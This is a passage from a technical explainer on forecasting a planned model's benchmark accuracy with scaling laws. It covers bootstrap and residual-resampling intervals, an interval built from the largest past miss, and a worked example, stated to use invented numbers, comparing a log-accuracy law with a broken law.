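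The usual method for step 7 is the bootstrap, which Krajewski and colleagues recommend for future work. The developer draws as many runs as there are in the series, allowing repeats, then refits the formula and makes a new forecast. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the forecasts form the interval. A sample of 24 runs drawn this way contains only about 15 different ones, which may be too few for a broken law and may omit the largest models. It is safer to keep every run and shuffle the residuals among them, after enlarging the residuals because fitting makes them smaller than the true noise. With six constants and 24 runs, the developer multiplies them by about 1.15. With either method, the developer must also add the noise in the large model's own score.

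A simpler interval extends above and below the forecast by the largest past miss. With five past forecasts, the next miss has a one-in-six chance of being the largest, assuming it is equally likely to take any rank among the six misses. The interval should then contain the true score about 83% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 19 past forecasts, which few developers will have.

### An invented example

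All the numbers in this example, including the forecasts, are invented. A developer has 24 training runs. The smallest used 10¹⁹ FLOPs and each later run used √2 times the compute of the one before, so the largest used 2.9 × 10²² FLOPs. The planned run will use four times as much compute as the largest. Each forecast in the table is therefore for four runs ahead, which is also a factor of four in compute.

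| Runs in the fit | Run forecast | Measured accuracy | Log-accuracy law | Broken law | Broken law's miss minus log-accuracy law's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16th | 52.0% | 53.1% | 47.8% | +3.1 |
| 14 | 18th | 56.4% | 57.2% | 58.7% | +1.5 |
| 16 | 20th | 60.1% | 61.6% | 60.7% | −0.9 |
| 18 | 22nd | 64.0% | 65.1% | 63.6% | −0.7 |
| 20 | 24th | 67.2% | 68.9% | 67.7% | −1.2 |

The log-accuracy law misses by 1.2 points on average and the broken law by 1.6. The mean paired difference is 0.4 points with a standard error of about 0.8, which is too small a difference to show which law forecasts better. Averaging the two forecasts with equal weights misses by 1.1 points, slightly less than either law alone.

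The order of the prediction errors is more informative. The broken law does badly with 12 or 14 runs but better than the competing law from 16 onward, which is consistent with needing more data to estimate its extra constants. The log-accuracy law predicts too high every time, by 0.8 to 1.7 points, which suggests that accuracy has a ceiling below 100%. The developer could add a ceiling to the law and repeat the whole test.

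The log-accuracy law, fitted to all 24 runs, forecasts 74.1% for the planned model, with a resampled interval of 73.3% to 74.9%. The broken law forecasts 71.9%, with an interval of 69.0% to 74.5%. The log-accuracy law's interval is narrower, but resampling measures only the effect of noise and cannot show whether a formula consistently forecasts too high. Subtracting the log-accuracy law's past overshoot lowers its forecast to between 72.4% and 73.3%, closer to the broken law's.

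Suppose the planned run is worth its cost only if the model scores at least 73%. The two forecasts then lead to opposite decisions. One more run at 4.1 × 10²² FLOPs would cost about 35% as much as the planned one, but it might not show which forecast is better. The forecasts for it might differ by only half a point, which is less than the sampling error on a test of 1,000 questions. The developer would do better to report both forecasts and ask whether a score of 72% would make the planned run a waste of money.
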